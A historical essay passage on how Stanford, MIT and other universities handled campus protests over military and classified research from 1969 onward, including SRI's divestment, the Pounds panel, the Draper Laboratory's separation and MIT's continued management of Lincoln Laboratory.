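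The April Third Movement went further in guidelines it printed during its sit-in at the Applied Electronics Laboratory. Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University* reproduces the text. Under them, Stanford and SRI would end classified research, counterinsurgency studies and applied military development, and together become a centre for research on health, ecology and social justice. A review board would hold open meetings and have the power to cancel contracts, and its members would have to accept the guidelines before joining.

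Under the heading "Why not severance?", the movement predicted that SRI's business leaders would have more freedom if Stanford let SRI go. It also predicted a profitable division of labour, in which Stanford would do basic research while SRI took the secret contracts that Stanford refused and hired Stanford's professors as consultants. Part of this soon came true, when some of the electronics laboratories' secret work moved to SRI after the April ban.

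Bauer and Cleaver were also wary of civilian research. SRI had studied smog since its early years, they wrote, mostly with money from business groups such as the Western Oil and Gas Association. When residents of Monterey County complained about pollution from a power plant at Moss Landing, SRI's head of environmental research testified for the plant's owner, whose president sat on SRI's board, and contradicted biologists from Stanford's own marine station. The testimony may have been correct, but the case suggests that a laboratory could drop weapons work and still answer to its funders, which is why the two students wanted control over SRI as well as new research subjects.

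Plans like these met the argument Frederick Terman had made at Stanford, that professors should be free to choose their research. *Remarks at May 17 2024 MIT Special Faculty Meeting* (2024) quotes a 1969 passage in which the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), an antiwar student group at MIT, summarised its opponents' case. The opponents feared that political tests for research would destroy the university's independence and invite attacks from pressure groups on the left and the right. The April Third Movement answered that scholars already accepted limits, such as the rule against experiments that endanger human subjects, whatever their scientific merit. It thought the real threat to academic freedom came from the Pentagon's share of research money, which steered scholars towards work for the powerful.

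The comparison with human subjects is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer can examine the danger to an experiment's subjects beforehand. To enforce a rule against weapons research, the reviewer has to predict what other people will do with the results, perhaps years later. MIT's inquiry ran into this difficulty.

### The March 4 research stoppage

The movement against military research at MIT grew out of a dinner conversation in the autumn of 1968. Guests at the house of Joel Feigenbaum, a physics graduate student, imagined what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the Vietnam War ended. They then settled on a one-day stoppage, which they could organise. On November 20 Feigenbaum and two other students took a draft statement to Kurt Gottfried, a visiting physics professor, who rewrote it and showed it to colleagues. Chomsky was among those who agreed to sign. The students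 formed SACC, and the organisers chose March 4, 1969 for the stoppage because two of the speakers they wanted were free that day.

The historical introduction to *March 4* (Allen, 1970), the published record of the talks, describes an uneasy alliance between students and professors. The students wanted a protest against the war and thought many professors were timid. The professors agreed about the war but did not want to put MIT at risk, even symbolically. The provost, Jerome Wiesner, doubted that a single day would achieve much and asked for a continuing study of the arms race. The introduction concedes that stopping basic research could embarrass a government but would not affect the industries that supplied the war, at least in the short run.

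Faculty support fell away once newspapers began writing about a "research strike". SACC kept the strike, while the professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists and persuaded the administration to endorse a day of talks on science and society. *Speaking Truth to Power*, a review in Bunk, says this split took most of the force out of the protest. SACC's petition had asked scientists to abandon weapons research and turn to social problems, and several of the professors who spoke wanted MIT to convert its military research or give it up. The review warns against crediting the talks with MIT's later decision to part with the Instrumentation Laboratory. It says the administration began to consider that seriously only after students tried to storm the building later in the spring.

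### The Pounds panel

In late April MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced a 22-member review panel at a faculty meeting. He asked it to consider how the special laboratories affected MIT's duties to teach, do research and serve the nation, according to AIP's archive catalogue *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Standing Committee on Special Laboratories records, 1969-1972*. The chairman, William Pounds, was dean of MIT's management school and a former Navy fighter pilot. He knew little about the laboratories and had no part in choosing the panel's members.

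Pounds described the panel's work forty years later in an oral history interview, MIT's *William F. Pounds* (2009). He said its membership was "like Noah's ark", with conservative and radical students, professors, laboratory staff, alumni and members of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing body. Many members thought the panel was a way to keep everyone quiet until summer. Johnson later wrote that it took "the steam out of the lab situation", as Knight notes. At the first meeting, on a Saturday morning, Pounds told the members they would meet from nine to five every day until they had a report. They met for 36 days. Chomsky was giving lectures at Oxford, so Pounds offered to pay for his flights, and Chomsky flew back and forth. A court stenographer recorded the discussions, and every MIT library had the transcript the next day.

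The panel's members spent the first week or so giving their views in turn on war, truth and the purpose of a university. Some thought a university should write, speak and teach but not do work that directly affected people's lives. Someone then asked about medical schools, which universities had run for a century, and the panel invited several medical deans to discuss the comparison. Most members came to accept that MIT should do practical work, with some kind of internal review.

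They also agreed to keep both laboratories, which surprised many people on campus. One group of members thought the military work was good and that MIT did it better than anyone else. Another thought it was evil but expected it to continue "under the cover of darkness" elsewhere, with worse supervision. Pounds kept asking what MIT should do and stopped the members from arguing over why. He said the two groups could reach the same conclusion because nobody made them agree on the reasons. Members who objected to something could add their own statement at the end.

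The method produced near-unanimity but postponed the disagreement. People who want a laboratory because its weapons are useful and people who want it so that they can restrain it will both vote to keep it, but they will disagree about its next contract.

The panel published a first report in May and a final one in the autumn. According to Time, it recommended that the laboratories:

- gradually start new programmes of domestic and social research;
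- reduce their secret military work; and
- refuse projects that involved developing a prototype weapons system, "except in times of grave national emergency".

It also wanted a standing committee of professors, students and laboratory staff to advise the president on which projects to accept or continue.

Chomsky's position changed between the two reports. In May, Knight writes, he appears to have signed the first one, which held that the laboratories "should continue research on defense problems". In September he refused to sign the final version and attached a separate statement. He now wanted to keep the laboratories out of offensive military action, counterinsurgency, one-sided escalation of the arms race and the actual development of weapons, and to limit them to systems "of a purely defensive and deterrent character".

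Knight thinks this changed little, because the military describes nearly everything it does as defence or deterrence. Michael Albert, MIT's student president in 1969 and later a close colleague of Chomsky's, described the position as "preserving war research with modest amendments". That seems a little harsh, since a ban on counterinsurgency would have ended a good deal of work for Vietnam. But the word "deterrent" was a weakness. The Poseidon missile was a deterrent by the usual definition, but its critics saw it as an escalation because each missile would carry several warheads. Chomsky did not change his view that MIT should keep the laboratories, and he was still defending it in December.

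### Three projects and the prototype line

The panel tried and failed to write a general test for separating acceptable weapons work from unacceptable work. It did reach verdicts on particular projects, and three of those verdicts show why the test was so hard to write.

Time reported that every member judged the Instrumentation Laboratory's guidance work for Poseidon inappropriate for MIT because the programme had moved beyond basic research. By that reasoning, MIT could have accepted the early research on guiding several warheads from one missile. In a text from that autumn, which Knight has republished, radicals complained that the new criteria would have let the laboratories do everything short of a weapon's final development.

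The panel objected to testing Lincoln Laboratory's foliage radar in a war zone because of the location and the equipment's immediate use. It did not rule out research on the radar itself.

The third project concerned flight control for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically. Most members accepted it because such aircraft might one day carry passengers between cities and because the work was a long way from a production prototype. Chomsky argued that governments friendly to the United States would mainly use them to put down uprisings. Both sides were guessing how the aircraft would be used, and further study of the project could not have shown who was right.

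The panel therefore relied on the stage of a project in one case, the place of its use in another and its likely purpose in the third. No single criterion would have produced all three verdicts. Considering only the stage would have required MIT to accept early research on any weapon, and considering only the likely purpose would have required it to settle the argument between Chomsky and the majority for every contract. The panel drew its firmest line at the prototype because that was the easiest thing to observe, and left the rest to the standing committee. Stanford had avoided this problem that April by judging projects only by whether they were secret.

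Pounds remembered the line a little differently. MIT would do research and "a good bit" of development but stay out of manufacturing, installation and testing. This seriously restricted Charles Stark Draper's laboratory, which wanted to see its guidance systems through to working equipment. Pounds said he had some sympathy with Draper's people, who felt they could not work at the level they wanted without doing those things. Time magazine also pointed out a flaw in the exception for emergencies: if MIT waited for a grave national emergency before building a prototype, it might not be able to finish one soon enough.

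### The Corporation's directive

By early October the Corporation's executive committee had adopted the panel's position as policy. MIT would accept no new contracts for weapons or weapons development, though it could continue "advancing the state of technology in areas that have defense applications".

The policy did not apply to existing contracts, some of which had years to run. *SACC, RLSDS confront Corporation* (Carhart and Kashi, 1969), an article in MIT's student newspaper, reported the dates given by Joseph O'Connor, an assistant to the vice president responsible for the special laboratories. One of the two main Poseidon contracts ran to September 1970 and the other to December 1973. Work might continue even after that, because MIT also had a "program commitment" to finish what it had promised. Another contract, worth less than $100,000, paid for a study of the next generation of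 guidance after Poseidon. When the reporter asked what counted as a "weapons system", O'Connor said that the president would probably decide, in consultation with the standing committee and other officials.

Jonathan Kabat, a biology graduate student and one of SACC's leaders, charged that MIT had signed a new Poseidon contract in June, after the panel had found the programme inappropriate. O'Connor said that the contract ending in 1973 had begun in fiscal 1969, but he did not say when MIT had signed it. That fiscal year ended on June 30, so the dates are consistent with Kabat's charge but do not prove it. SACC had been demanding the expiry dates of all war-related contracts, and an MIT official felt obliged to give out some of them. This lends some support to Chomsky's argument, because students would have had much less influence over an independent company.

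Kabat made his charge on October 3 at a meeting of the Corporation. Administrators and campus police had blocked the door with tables, but around twenty students got in after a struggle of about two minutes and some bargaining. One of them, George Katsiaficas, asked the members how many opposed the war, and most raised their hands. He then asked why they were helping to perpetuate it. The Rosa Luxemburg chapter of Students for a Democratic Society demanded an immediate end to war research, with no layoffs or pay cuts for the people who did it. That condition would have made conversion far more expensive, since MIT would have had to find civilian money for every salary at once.

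On October 22 the faculty voted 450 to 11 to keep both laboratories for a trial period while they looked for civilian work. Johnson told the meeting that MIT would not renew the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance. He also said he was not sure MIT could raise enough money to change the laboratories, and that it might have to cut its ties with them if it could not, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969).

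### Scarce money and a reluctant staff

Draper opposed the new policy openly. "I have no objection to starting a laboratory for urban problems," he told The Harvard Crimson (*M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*). "But why tear down what we've already built up?" He thought that defence research was vital and that civilian work should not replace it. He also predicted that some researchers would leave for better-paid jobs once they found there was little money for civilian projects. MIT replaced him as director with Charles Miller, the head of its civil engineering department, who had applied computers to urban planning. The Crimson described this as a retirement in its headline and as a firing in a later article.

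Draper was right about the money. The Pentagon gave his laboratory about $27 million a year, half its budget. MIT administrators agreed that civilian money on a comparable scale would have to come from Washington, but the Nixon administration was cutting the federal budget. The only new source in sight was a $1 million Ford Foundation grant, less than 4 percent of what the Pentagon paid each year.

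On October 28 the November Action Coalition, a group of radical organisations, released a private memorandum from Miller to Johnson about the grant. Sternhell reported in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* that Miller described the Urban Systems Laboratory, MIT's main centre for civilian research, as $500,000 short and expecting to phase out its support for professors and students. Miller warned that people would be angry to see Ford's money go to the special laboratories at the same moment, and would take it as a reaction to radical students. He wrote that the money could ease some of the "very serious pressure and morale problems" at the Instrumentation Laboratory, but that it would be a mistake to neglect the urban laboratory "while giving a misleading illusion" of converting the Instrumentation Laboratory.

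The coalition said the memorandum proved that conversion was a fraud and that war research would go on. Miller denied this and said there was more than one way to reach "the basic objective of conversion". He complained that a thief had stolen a private letter. The coalition's spokesmen had claimed the document came anonymously in the mail, but one of the group's leaders later admitted that somebody had taken it from Johnson's office.

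MIT had chosen Miller as the laboratory's new director partly for his interest in cities, but his words show that he did not believe $1 million would convert it. They do not show that he wanted to protect weapons work. He and Draper had come close to agreeing. Draper wanted MIT to put its urban research in a separate laboratory, and Miller pointed out that MIT already had one and was letting it run out of money. If the aim was more civilian research, paying the people already doing it looked like a better use of Ford's grant than retraining missile engineers.

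Some of the anger came from confusion about what MIT had promised. Sternhell noted that the university had never officially said it would convert the Instrumentation Laboratory. Miller spoke of a "sense of balance" between civilian and Pentagon work, which the laboratory already had by one measure, since about half its income came from civilian sources. The radicals understood conversion to mean that the weapons work would end.

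### The November protests

The coalition announced a demonstration at the Instrumentation Laboratory for November 4, but it had little support on campus. The faculty gave Johnson a standing ovation when he promised to call the police against any violence, and the undergraduate senate backed him too. The laboratory's staff fitted heavy screens over the windows and kept planks ready to bar the doors. Police confronted the demonstrators outside one of the missile laboratories that week, and seven protesters were injured. Knight writes that courts eventually sent six students to prison in connection with MIT's efforts to contain the protests.

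After the October vote, one of the radicals had predicted that missile work would continue through the trial period until protesters either stopped it or closed the laboratories. In a sense the trial ended before anyone could test this, when Johnson announced in May 1970 that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory and keep Lincoln. The AIP catalogue dates the faculty's vote to appoint a standing committee on the laboratories to the same month, although Johnson had told the October meeting that such a committee already existed. If the catalogue is right, the faculty did not vote to appoint the committee meant to advise on contracts until MIT was giving up the laboratory whose contracts had caused most of the trouble.

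## Divesting the laboratory: Draper, SRI and others

Stanford's trustees decided to divest SRI on May 13, 1969, five months before MIT's faculty voted for a trial of civilian work. On May 20, 1970, seven months into that trial, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that MIT would divest the Instrumentation Laboratory. Neither university wanted to close its laboratory. After divestment, the staff could keep their projects and military sponsors, but the university would no longer own the laboratory or be responsible for it.

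### Why the universities let go

When they announced the decision, the trustees said they had considered merging SRI with the university but concluded that this would commit Stanford to applied contract research on a scale "completely foreign to our concept of an educational institution of high quality", as Leslie quotes them. They also did not want to restrict SRI's contracts, because they thought that special restraints, or an attempt to reform SRI by fiat, would only cripple a first-rate research organisation.

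Johnson's first reason was openness. In an interview for *Draper at 25*, by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, a history the laboratory published for its twenty-fifth year of independence, he said that "the concept of a university is based on open research". He remembered being surprised, in his early days at MIT, that some students' theses were classified. He thought missile guidance work on a campus had been easy to justify in wartime and much harder in peacetime. But openness cannot have been his only reason, because MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also did secret work.

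The people who ran the laboratories had practical reasons for wanting to separate. Morgan and colleagues write that an independent laboratory could make decisions without going through MIT's hierarchy, and could charge a fee on its contracts to build reserves while still costing the government less. This is the company's own account, and one of its authors, Joseph O'Connor, helped plan the separation. But the complaint had some basis, since MIT's reviewers had delayed the laboratory's proposal for its most important new contract. At SRI, a poll of employees found little sympathy for any restrictions on contracts and considerable support for leaving Stanford altogether.

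The argument that restrictions would damage a good laboratory could not persuade people who thought SRI's work on chemical weapons was wrong, because they wanted to damage that work.

At Stanford, the people who wanted to keep the laboratory within reach of its critics could point to the university's powers over it. According to Bauer and Cleaver, the two students who wrote the minority report, the trustees had elected SRI's directors every year since 1946 and could dissolve the institute whenever they chose. People also moved between the two institutions, and by 1968 Stanford was supplying SRI with 53 consultants while 14 members of SRI's staff taught at the university. After the separation, SRI's board chose its own successors, as Cook (1980) noted in *Planning for research freedom at SRI*. The institute had no endowment and depended on contracts, so directors who wanted to turn a sponsor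 down had little other money to use, and nobody outside SRI could replace directors who accepted the contract.

But the trustees' powers had not kept SRI out of chemical weapons or counterinsurgency work. Nor did Stanford's ownership do much to protect dissenters inside SRI. According to a Look magazine story retold in an editor's note printed with the minority report, SRI's president said at a meeting that no researcher had to take on a project he found morally objectionable. A young physicist contradicted him, saying that he had come under pressure to do chemical warfare research. SRI fired the physicist.

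Pete Valenti, a former SRI employee, gave another example in the SRI Alumni Association's *August 2007 Newsletter* (2007). During a protest, he went to a second-floor window and found FBI personnel there, along with SRI staff who were using binoculars to identify colleagues among the demonstrators. Someone told him that those colleagues might lose their security clearances and, as a result, their jobs. He was recalling events from nearly forty years earlier, but the threat was plausible, because the government controlled the clearances and SRI depended on them. Most of Stanford's students and professors could criticise SRI without running that risk. If the university divested SRI, much of the questioning would fall to employees who could lose their jobs for it.

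### SRI and the rejected covenants

The committee that studied Stanford's relationship with SRI had five faculty members, five students and two members appointed by the president, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Stanford-SRI Study Committee Records*. Its 52-page report came out on April 14, 1969, while the April Third Movement was occupying the Applied Electronics Laboratory. Seven of the twelve signed the majority's statement. The chairman, Kenneth Scott, instead wrote a separate statement with Richard Lyman and David Nivison, according to the contents list on A3M Reunion, a website that preserves the movement's documents.

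The majority wanted SRI to buy itself from the university, subject to restrictive covenants that would bind it after the sale. These would have ruled out research on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and anything else that was "morally offensive". Leslie describes the plan as a compromise between converting SRI and freeing it completely.

The covenants would have been hard to write. Bauer and Cleaver quoted the Joint Chiefs of Staff's dictionary of military terms, which defined counterinsurgency to include political, economic, psychological and civic measures as well as military ones. SRI had proposed a land reform study in South Vietnam whose political results would "contribute to winning the war". Under the Pentagon's definition that study was counterinsurgency, but most people would have taken it for foreign aid. A covenant using that definition could have stopped a good deal of SRI's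 economic work in Asia, while a narrower one would have allowed the land reform study.

Enforcement looked even harder. Some of the contracts were secret, so Stanford would have needed inspectors with clearances and a right to read the files of an organisation it no longer owned. Some committee members called the moral covenants "hazy" and thought the university should not try to enforce them. They wanted Stanford to get the best return it could on SRI and spend the money where it would do the most good. This would have avoided the enforcement problem, but Stanford would have given up on influencing the research.

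SRI's staff disliked both of the committee's main proposals. They thought the majority's plan was beyond SRI's means and found the students' plan for an oversight committee insulting. But one employee wrote to SRI's president, Charles Anderson, that the staff were "guilty" of research that outraged the students' moral sense, and that Stanford should keep SRI and give it new guidelines. The Palo Alto Times told Stanford to "cut cord to SRI", but a week later The Stanford Daily told it to keep the institute.

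The April Third Movement tried to discourage buyers. According to A3M Reunion, the movement planned an advertisement in The Wall Street Journal titled "SRI is a Bad Risk". It also appealed to SRI's employees, inviting them to lunch in a park and asking Anderson to let them watch the trustees' hearing on closed-circuit television. Early in May the faculty senate urged more study and a decision by the autumn.

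On May 13 the trustees announced that they would divest SRI without restrictions, rejecting both the students' plan and the majority's proposed covenants. They said they hoped an independent SRI would commit itself to a stronger social agenda.

Students answered by blocking the entrance to SRI's annex in the Stanford Industrial Park, where it did its counterinsurgency work. They let the air out of car tires and barricaded intersections, and the police drove them back to campus with clubs and tear gas. Leslie reports 16 arrests, and the alumni newsletter reports 93. The newsletter also dates the trustees' vote two weeks after this protest, as if it were a response to the violence. That must be a mistake, since a flyer calling for the protest quotes the trustees' statement of May 13. But the newsletter rightly describes the vote as a defeat for the protesters, who had wanted more control over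 SRI and ended up with none.

The trustees published their terms in January 1970. SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross operating revenue each year until the payments reached $25 million. Based on SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, the annual payment would be $580,000, slightly less than the university had advanced to SRI in its early years. At that rate, SRI would have needed 43 years to pay the full price.

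SRI grew quickly, however. Woodward's *SRI International, Inc*, a company history, gives its revenue as $163 million in 1981 and $300 million in 1991. If revenue rose steadily and the terms stayed the same, the payments would have reached $25 million around 1987 or 1988. Both Woodward and the alumni newsletter say the payments reached that total, but neither gives a date. After nearly two decades of inflation, the later payments were worth much less than the same sums in 1970.

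The formula also gave Stanford a financial interest in the kind of research it had banned on campus. SRI continued doing classified research after the sale, and while the payments lasted, Stanford received 1 percent of all SRI's revenue, including what the Pentagon paid. Covenants that made SRI refuse contracts would have reduced Stanford's income as well as SRI's.

SRI also had to drop "Stanford" from its name. It became independent in 1970 and changed its name to SRI International in 1977, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Stanford Research Institute records*.

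### How MIT parted with the Instrumentation Laboratory

MIT took longer. A directive from its Corporation in October 1969 had ruled out new design work for systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", and MIT first had to find out whether its two laboratories could serve their sponsors without taking on such work. On January 1, 1970, MIT renamed the Instrumentation Laboratory the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, after the man it had just removed as director.

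During the trial year a committee led by the chemist John Sheehan, known at MIT as the "Morals Committee", reviewed every research proposal from the two laboratories for breaches of the new policy. Morgan and colleagues describe the committee as already working before Johnson's announcement, so the faculty vote of May 1970 probably confirmed one that already existed.

The hardest proposal was for the guidance system of Trident I, the missile that would follow Poseidon on the Navy's submarines. Managers considered this contract the key to the laboratory's future. MIT delayed the proposal because it doubted the work would meet the new standard.

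The doubt was reasonable, given how the laboratory worked for the Navy. As design agent for the missile's guidance system, it completed the design with industrial partners, built prototypes for the test flights and then checked the drawings that the Navy would use to buy production models from manufacturers. The Pounds panel had set its firmest limit at prototypes. If MIT applied that limit, the laboratory would have to give up the stages of the job that the Navy most wanted from it.

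When Johnson announced his decision on May 20, he said that Lincoln's programmes complied with the policy and the Draper Laboratory's did not. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* reported that the decision "rested heavily" on the October directive, which it wrongly described as a ban on military research. The directive covered only weapons for deployment, so Lincoln could go on with defence research that MIT's vice president for research, Albert Hill, called "not so close to the hardware."

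The shortage of civilian money, which Johnson had raised the previous October, was much the same problem, because without that money the laboratory could not both follow the policy and keep its staff.

Some MIT officials feared the decision would hurt the university's finances and public relations, and tried to have it reversed. They failed, but Johnson had promised to carry out the separation responsibly, and MIT took three years to complete it.

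In the first stage the laboratory became a separate division of MIT with its own board of directors, which reported to Johnson and to the Corporation's executive committee. Hill chaired the board. He had worked on radar at MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory and later served at the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose Princeton building students had blockaded in 1967. The other directors were senior MIT officials and people from industry, banking and foundations. Unlike the Pounds panel, which had included radical students, the board had no student members.

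Hill soon made Draper the division's temporary president, which put him back in charge of the laboratory. The two men were about the same age and got along well. Hill said later that Draper was unhappy because he loved MIT, "and here was his love putting him in this horrible position." Robert Duffy, who succeeded Draper, called Hill a "damper" between Draper and the vocal minority of the faculty who wanted MIT to give up the laboratories.

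The board had to decide what the laboratory should become. The Crimson had reported that it would go to "corporate owners", and a task force of five considered three possibilities:

- the employees could buy the laboratory, using their retirement fund as capital;
- a large defence contractor could take it over as an operating division; or
- it could become an independent nonprofit corporation.

The first option would have tied the staff's pensions to the same military contracts as their salaries. The second would have made it hard for the laboratory to remain a neutral adviser to the government, which used the laboratory's designs when buying equipment from competing manufacturers. The board chose the nonprofit corporation.

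MIT's *Report of the President* (1972), which covers the academic year 1970–71, includes Johnson's account of the delay. He called the process "disengagement" and said that MIT had a duty to keep the laboratory sound during it. He supposed that a general decline in the laboratory's main field was slowing the process. At the height of the Apollo programme the laboratory had employed more than 2,000 people, half of them on NASA contracts, and by 1971 the moon landings were coming to an end. If MIT had divested the laboratory at once, the laboratory might have failed. It was also a bad time to reduce the laboratory's dependence on missile work, because its military work became more valuable as Apollo wound down.

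In 1971, while the laboratory was still a division of MIT, the Navy put it in charge of designing and developing the Trident I guidance system. Doubts about whether this work belonged at MIT had held up the proposal the year before. MIT seems to have been the legal contractor, because the laboratory's contracts remained agreements between the government and the university until the separation. MIT's policy on weapons no longer seems to have been an obstacle once the university had promised to give up the laboratory. Those who had supported divestiture to end MIT's part in such weapons had to wait two more years, while the laboratory worked on Trident.

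### Contracts, staff, buildings and overhead

Before the laboratory could leave, all its government contracts had to be transferred through novation, in which the parties agree to replace one contractor with another under the same contract. David Driscoll, a member of the task force, led the effort, and the government agreed to transfer every contract. The Pentagon was keen to help. John Foster, its director of research and engineering, thought the laboratory important to national defence and did more than any other official to bring about the separation. He later joined the laboratory's board.

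The staff lost very little. O'Connor recalled that MIT did not rush the sensitive questions of status and benefits, and the employees kept all their benefits. They could also still use MIT's libraries, medical department and athletic facilities. The radicals of 1969 had demanded an end to war research with no layoffs or pay cuts. The staff got most of that security, but the research continued.

The new managers came from the armed forces. In 1971 Hill recruited Duffy, an Air Force brigadier general who had trained at the laboratory and run guidance programmes for several intercontinental missiles. Duffy became the laboratory's first president as an independent corporation. His vice president, John Kirk, was a Naval Academy graduate who had been technical adviser to the American commanders in Vietnam. These were sensible appointments because the laboratory had to keep the military's confidence.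 They also support part of the case against divestiture, since the new managers had spent their careers with the laboratory's sponsors.

The Draper Laboratory became independent of MIT on July 1, 1973. It still occupied fourteen buildings around Cambridge, and employees rode a shuttle bus between them. The board wanted to stay as close to MIT as possible, and in August 1974 it signed a long lease on a new 450,000-square-foot building in Technology Square. The building opened in September 1976.

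Divesting the Draper Laboratory cost MIT overhead income, the part of a government contract that helps to pay for a university's buildings, libraries and administration. A large laboratory's contracts therefore help to fund the main campus. The Boston Globe (1971) reported that the main campus received about $50 million a year in federal research support, less than half as much as the two big laboratories. It listed replacing $5 million among the main problems facing Jerome Wiesner, who was about to succeed Johnson as president. That was probably the income MIT expected to lose with Draper. It would have been a serious sum, but MIT broke even in 1970–71 without drawing on its endowment. Balancing the budget would be harder once the laboratory left, though MIT kept Lincoln and so never had to replace the income from both.

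### Columbia, Cornell and Michigan

Columbia had moved faster than either of them, handing its secret electronics research to a new nonprofit, the Riverside Research Institute, in the autumn of 1967. University officials said the institute would have no corporate or financial connection with Columbia. The Michigan Daily's *More Schools Spurn Military's Secrecy* (1967) suggested that they wanted to avoid a dispute like Cornell's. Columbia gave up only the secret part of the work. MIT's test was closeness to weapons, but it gave up the whole laboratory, including its open work for NASA as well as its missile work.

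Cornell took five years to divest the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and its first attempt at a sale fell through. The faculty voted in October 1967 to cut ties with the laboratory, and in 1968 the university accepted a $25 million offer from a company called EDP Technology. Some of the laboratory's employees, who had made a lower bid, went to court to stop the sale. In 1971 New York's highest court ruled that Cornell could sell, but by then EDP Technology could not raise the money. In 1972 Cornell turned the laboratory into a commercial company, Calspan, and sold the shares to the public. Before the court case ended, the April Third Movement was handing out a paper on what had happened to Cornell's war research, as part of its campaign to stop Stanford from selling SRI.

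Michigan gave up the Willow Run Laboratories in 1972, when they became an independent nonprofit, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan. The university had always kept them at some distance, so the separation was simpler than at MIT. Unlike Stanford, Michigan did not also ban classified research, and its professors could still take classified contracts on campus.

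## Keeping a secret laboratory off campus: Lincoln Laboratory

MIT gave up the Draper Laboratory but kept Lincoln, which marked its seventy-fifth anniversary in 2026 (Foy and Gaines, *Then and now*, 2026). This choice rests on the view that a university may manage secret work for the government if the work happens off campus, where most students and professors never need to go. MIT worked out the arrangement in the early 1950s, long before anyone protested against it.

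### Why MIT built Lincoln outside Cambridge

James Killian, MIT's president from 1948 to 1959, was reluctant to set up another large military laboratory so soon after the wartime one. When the Air Force asked for help with air defence, he suggested that MIT first gather scientists and engineers from around the country for a summer study of the problem. MIT took on the study partly for national defence and partly because it thought a new laboratory would help the area's small electronics firms. The study recommended a laboratory that MIT would run for the Army, Navy and Air Force. According to Chan and colleagues, Killian asked the Secretary of the Air Force to confirm that the work was in the public interest and justified the "severe problems" it would cause an educational institution.

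In about 1953, the laboratory moved into new buildings near Hanscom Field, an air base in the suburb of Bedford. The campus had little room for classified research, and Killian believed MIT should not be doing it in Cambridge anyway. Even so, MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory stayed in Cambridge and designed missile guidance there for another two decades.

MIT's written policy changed more slowly. In 1952 it allowed classified contracts only during a national emergency, and only if nobody else could do the work more effectively. By 1961 the Cold War had lasted longer than any ordinary emergency, and MIT accepted in its policy that the need for secret work would "continue for some time". The 1966 version exempted the Instrumentation and Lincoln Laboratories and allowed secret work elsewhere only in "the most exceptional circumstances". Under the 1952 rule, Lincoln would have had to justify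 its secret work again once the emergency passed, but the 1966 exemption had no time limit.

Some people at MIT remained uneasy. The university discussed changing or ending its relationship with the two laboratories in 1956 and again in 1963, but did nothing. In 1965 its visiting committee on sponsored research warned against "unwarranted growth" at both.

### Why MIT kept it in 1970

In May 1970 Howard Johnson said that MIT could keep managing Lincoln in "essentially the same frame" as before, because Lincoln's programmes, unlike the Draper Laboratory's, mostly stopped short of weapons for deployment. Lincoln had set this pattern with its first big project, an air defence network called SAGE, when it built the prototype and then industry and the Pentagon built the system across the continent.

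Distance probably helped Lincoln too. Protesters could walk to the Instrumentation Laboratory's buildings from their classes.

The distinction Johnson drew looks less clear today. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) says that 60 percent of the laboratory's programmes involve prototype engineering. One product, a six-pound interceptor for shooting down drones, costs a tenth as much as current alternatives and takes less than two hours to assemble. The laboratory also transferred technology 55 times in 2025, either directly into military programmes or to industry for production. The interceptor is defensive, and Lincoln still leaves mass production to others, but the Pounds panel of 1969 had wanted both laboratories to stay away from weapons prototypes. MIT no longer seems to apply such a test. The criteria for accepting research in MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research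 Support*, last updated in 2024, cover supervision, staff time, space and the overall balance of the programme, but not how close a project is to a weapon.

### How MIT and the Pentagon govern it

Lincoln is a federally funded research and development center, an organisation that the government pays for and an outside body runs. Such centers exist to do work that neither the government's own laboratories nor ordinary contractors can do as well. MIT operates Lincoln under a contract with the Air Force on a "no-loss, no-gain" basis, meaning the government reimburses costs but pays no fee. The laboratory may not compete with private industry.

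Each year a Pentagon committee reviews the laboratory's proposed programme for the coming year and its five-year plan. In 2025 the committee's members came from the Army, Navy and Air Force, the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and the agency that runs spy satellites. MIT's president appoints the university's own advisory board, which meets twice a year to review the direction of the programmes and reports to the provost, the university's chief academic officer.

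Only a few people on the main campus can see the secret work. In 2002 the government required fifteen of them to hold clearances: the president, the provost, the vice presidents and the executive committee of the Corporation. Perhaps seventy-five professors also had clearances, but most held them through other bodies, such as the Department of Energy or the Air Force.

### The 2002 faculty committee

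MIT re-examined the boundary a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. MIT News' *New committee to look at Institute policies on scientific information access, disclosure* listed the questions that the provost and the chair of the faculty wanted answered. One concerned a gap in the rules, which covered classified research on campus but did not mention classified documents. The committee's chair, Sheila Widnall, was an engineer who had been Secretary of the Air Force in the Clinton administration, as MIT News noted, so nobody could easily dismiss its conclusions as hostile to the military. It recommended that:

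- nobody should do classified research on campus;
- no student should need a clearance, or access to classified material, for thesis research; and
- MIT should not store classified documents on campus.

The existing policy let the provost approve exceptions, but no provost had approved one since 1975. That record was easier to keep because the policy did not cover Lincoln, where professors could take secret projects instead.

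The committee considered public service the only good reason for MIT to do secret research. It decided that other motives, including funding, career advancement, access to the best technology and individual patriotism, did not justify restrictions on campus. This position contradicts Frederick Terman's defence of secret research at Stanford. The committee also thought that an open campus served national security better than a closed one, because secrecy would slow the science the country depended on. In an emergency, the provost could permit restricted access for a limited time, for example if the government urgently needed a campus facility to analyse biological material.

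A boundary like this works only if everyone can tell what is secret. Classified research has well-understood rules, but officials had begun asking MIT to let them check unclassified results for "sensitive" information, a term that nobody had defined. MIT had refused every request, and the committee wanted it to keep refusing. This position was consistent with a 1985 Reagan administration directive, still in force, which said that officials who needed to control the results of federally funded fundamental research should classify them. *Security versus Openness*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly warned that officials could apply such a vague label far more broadly than necessary.

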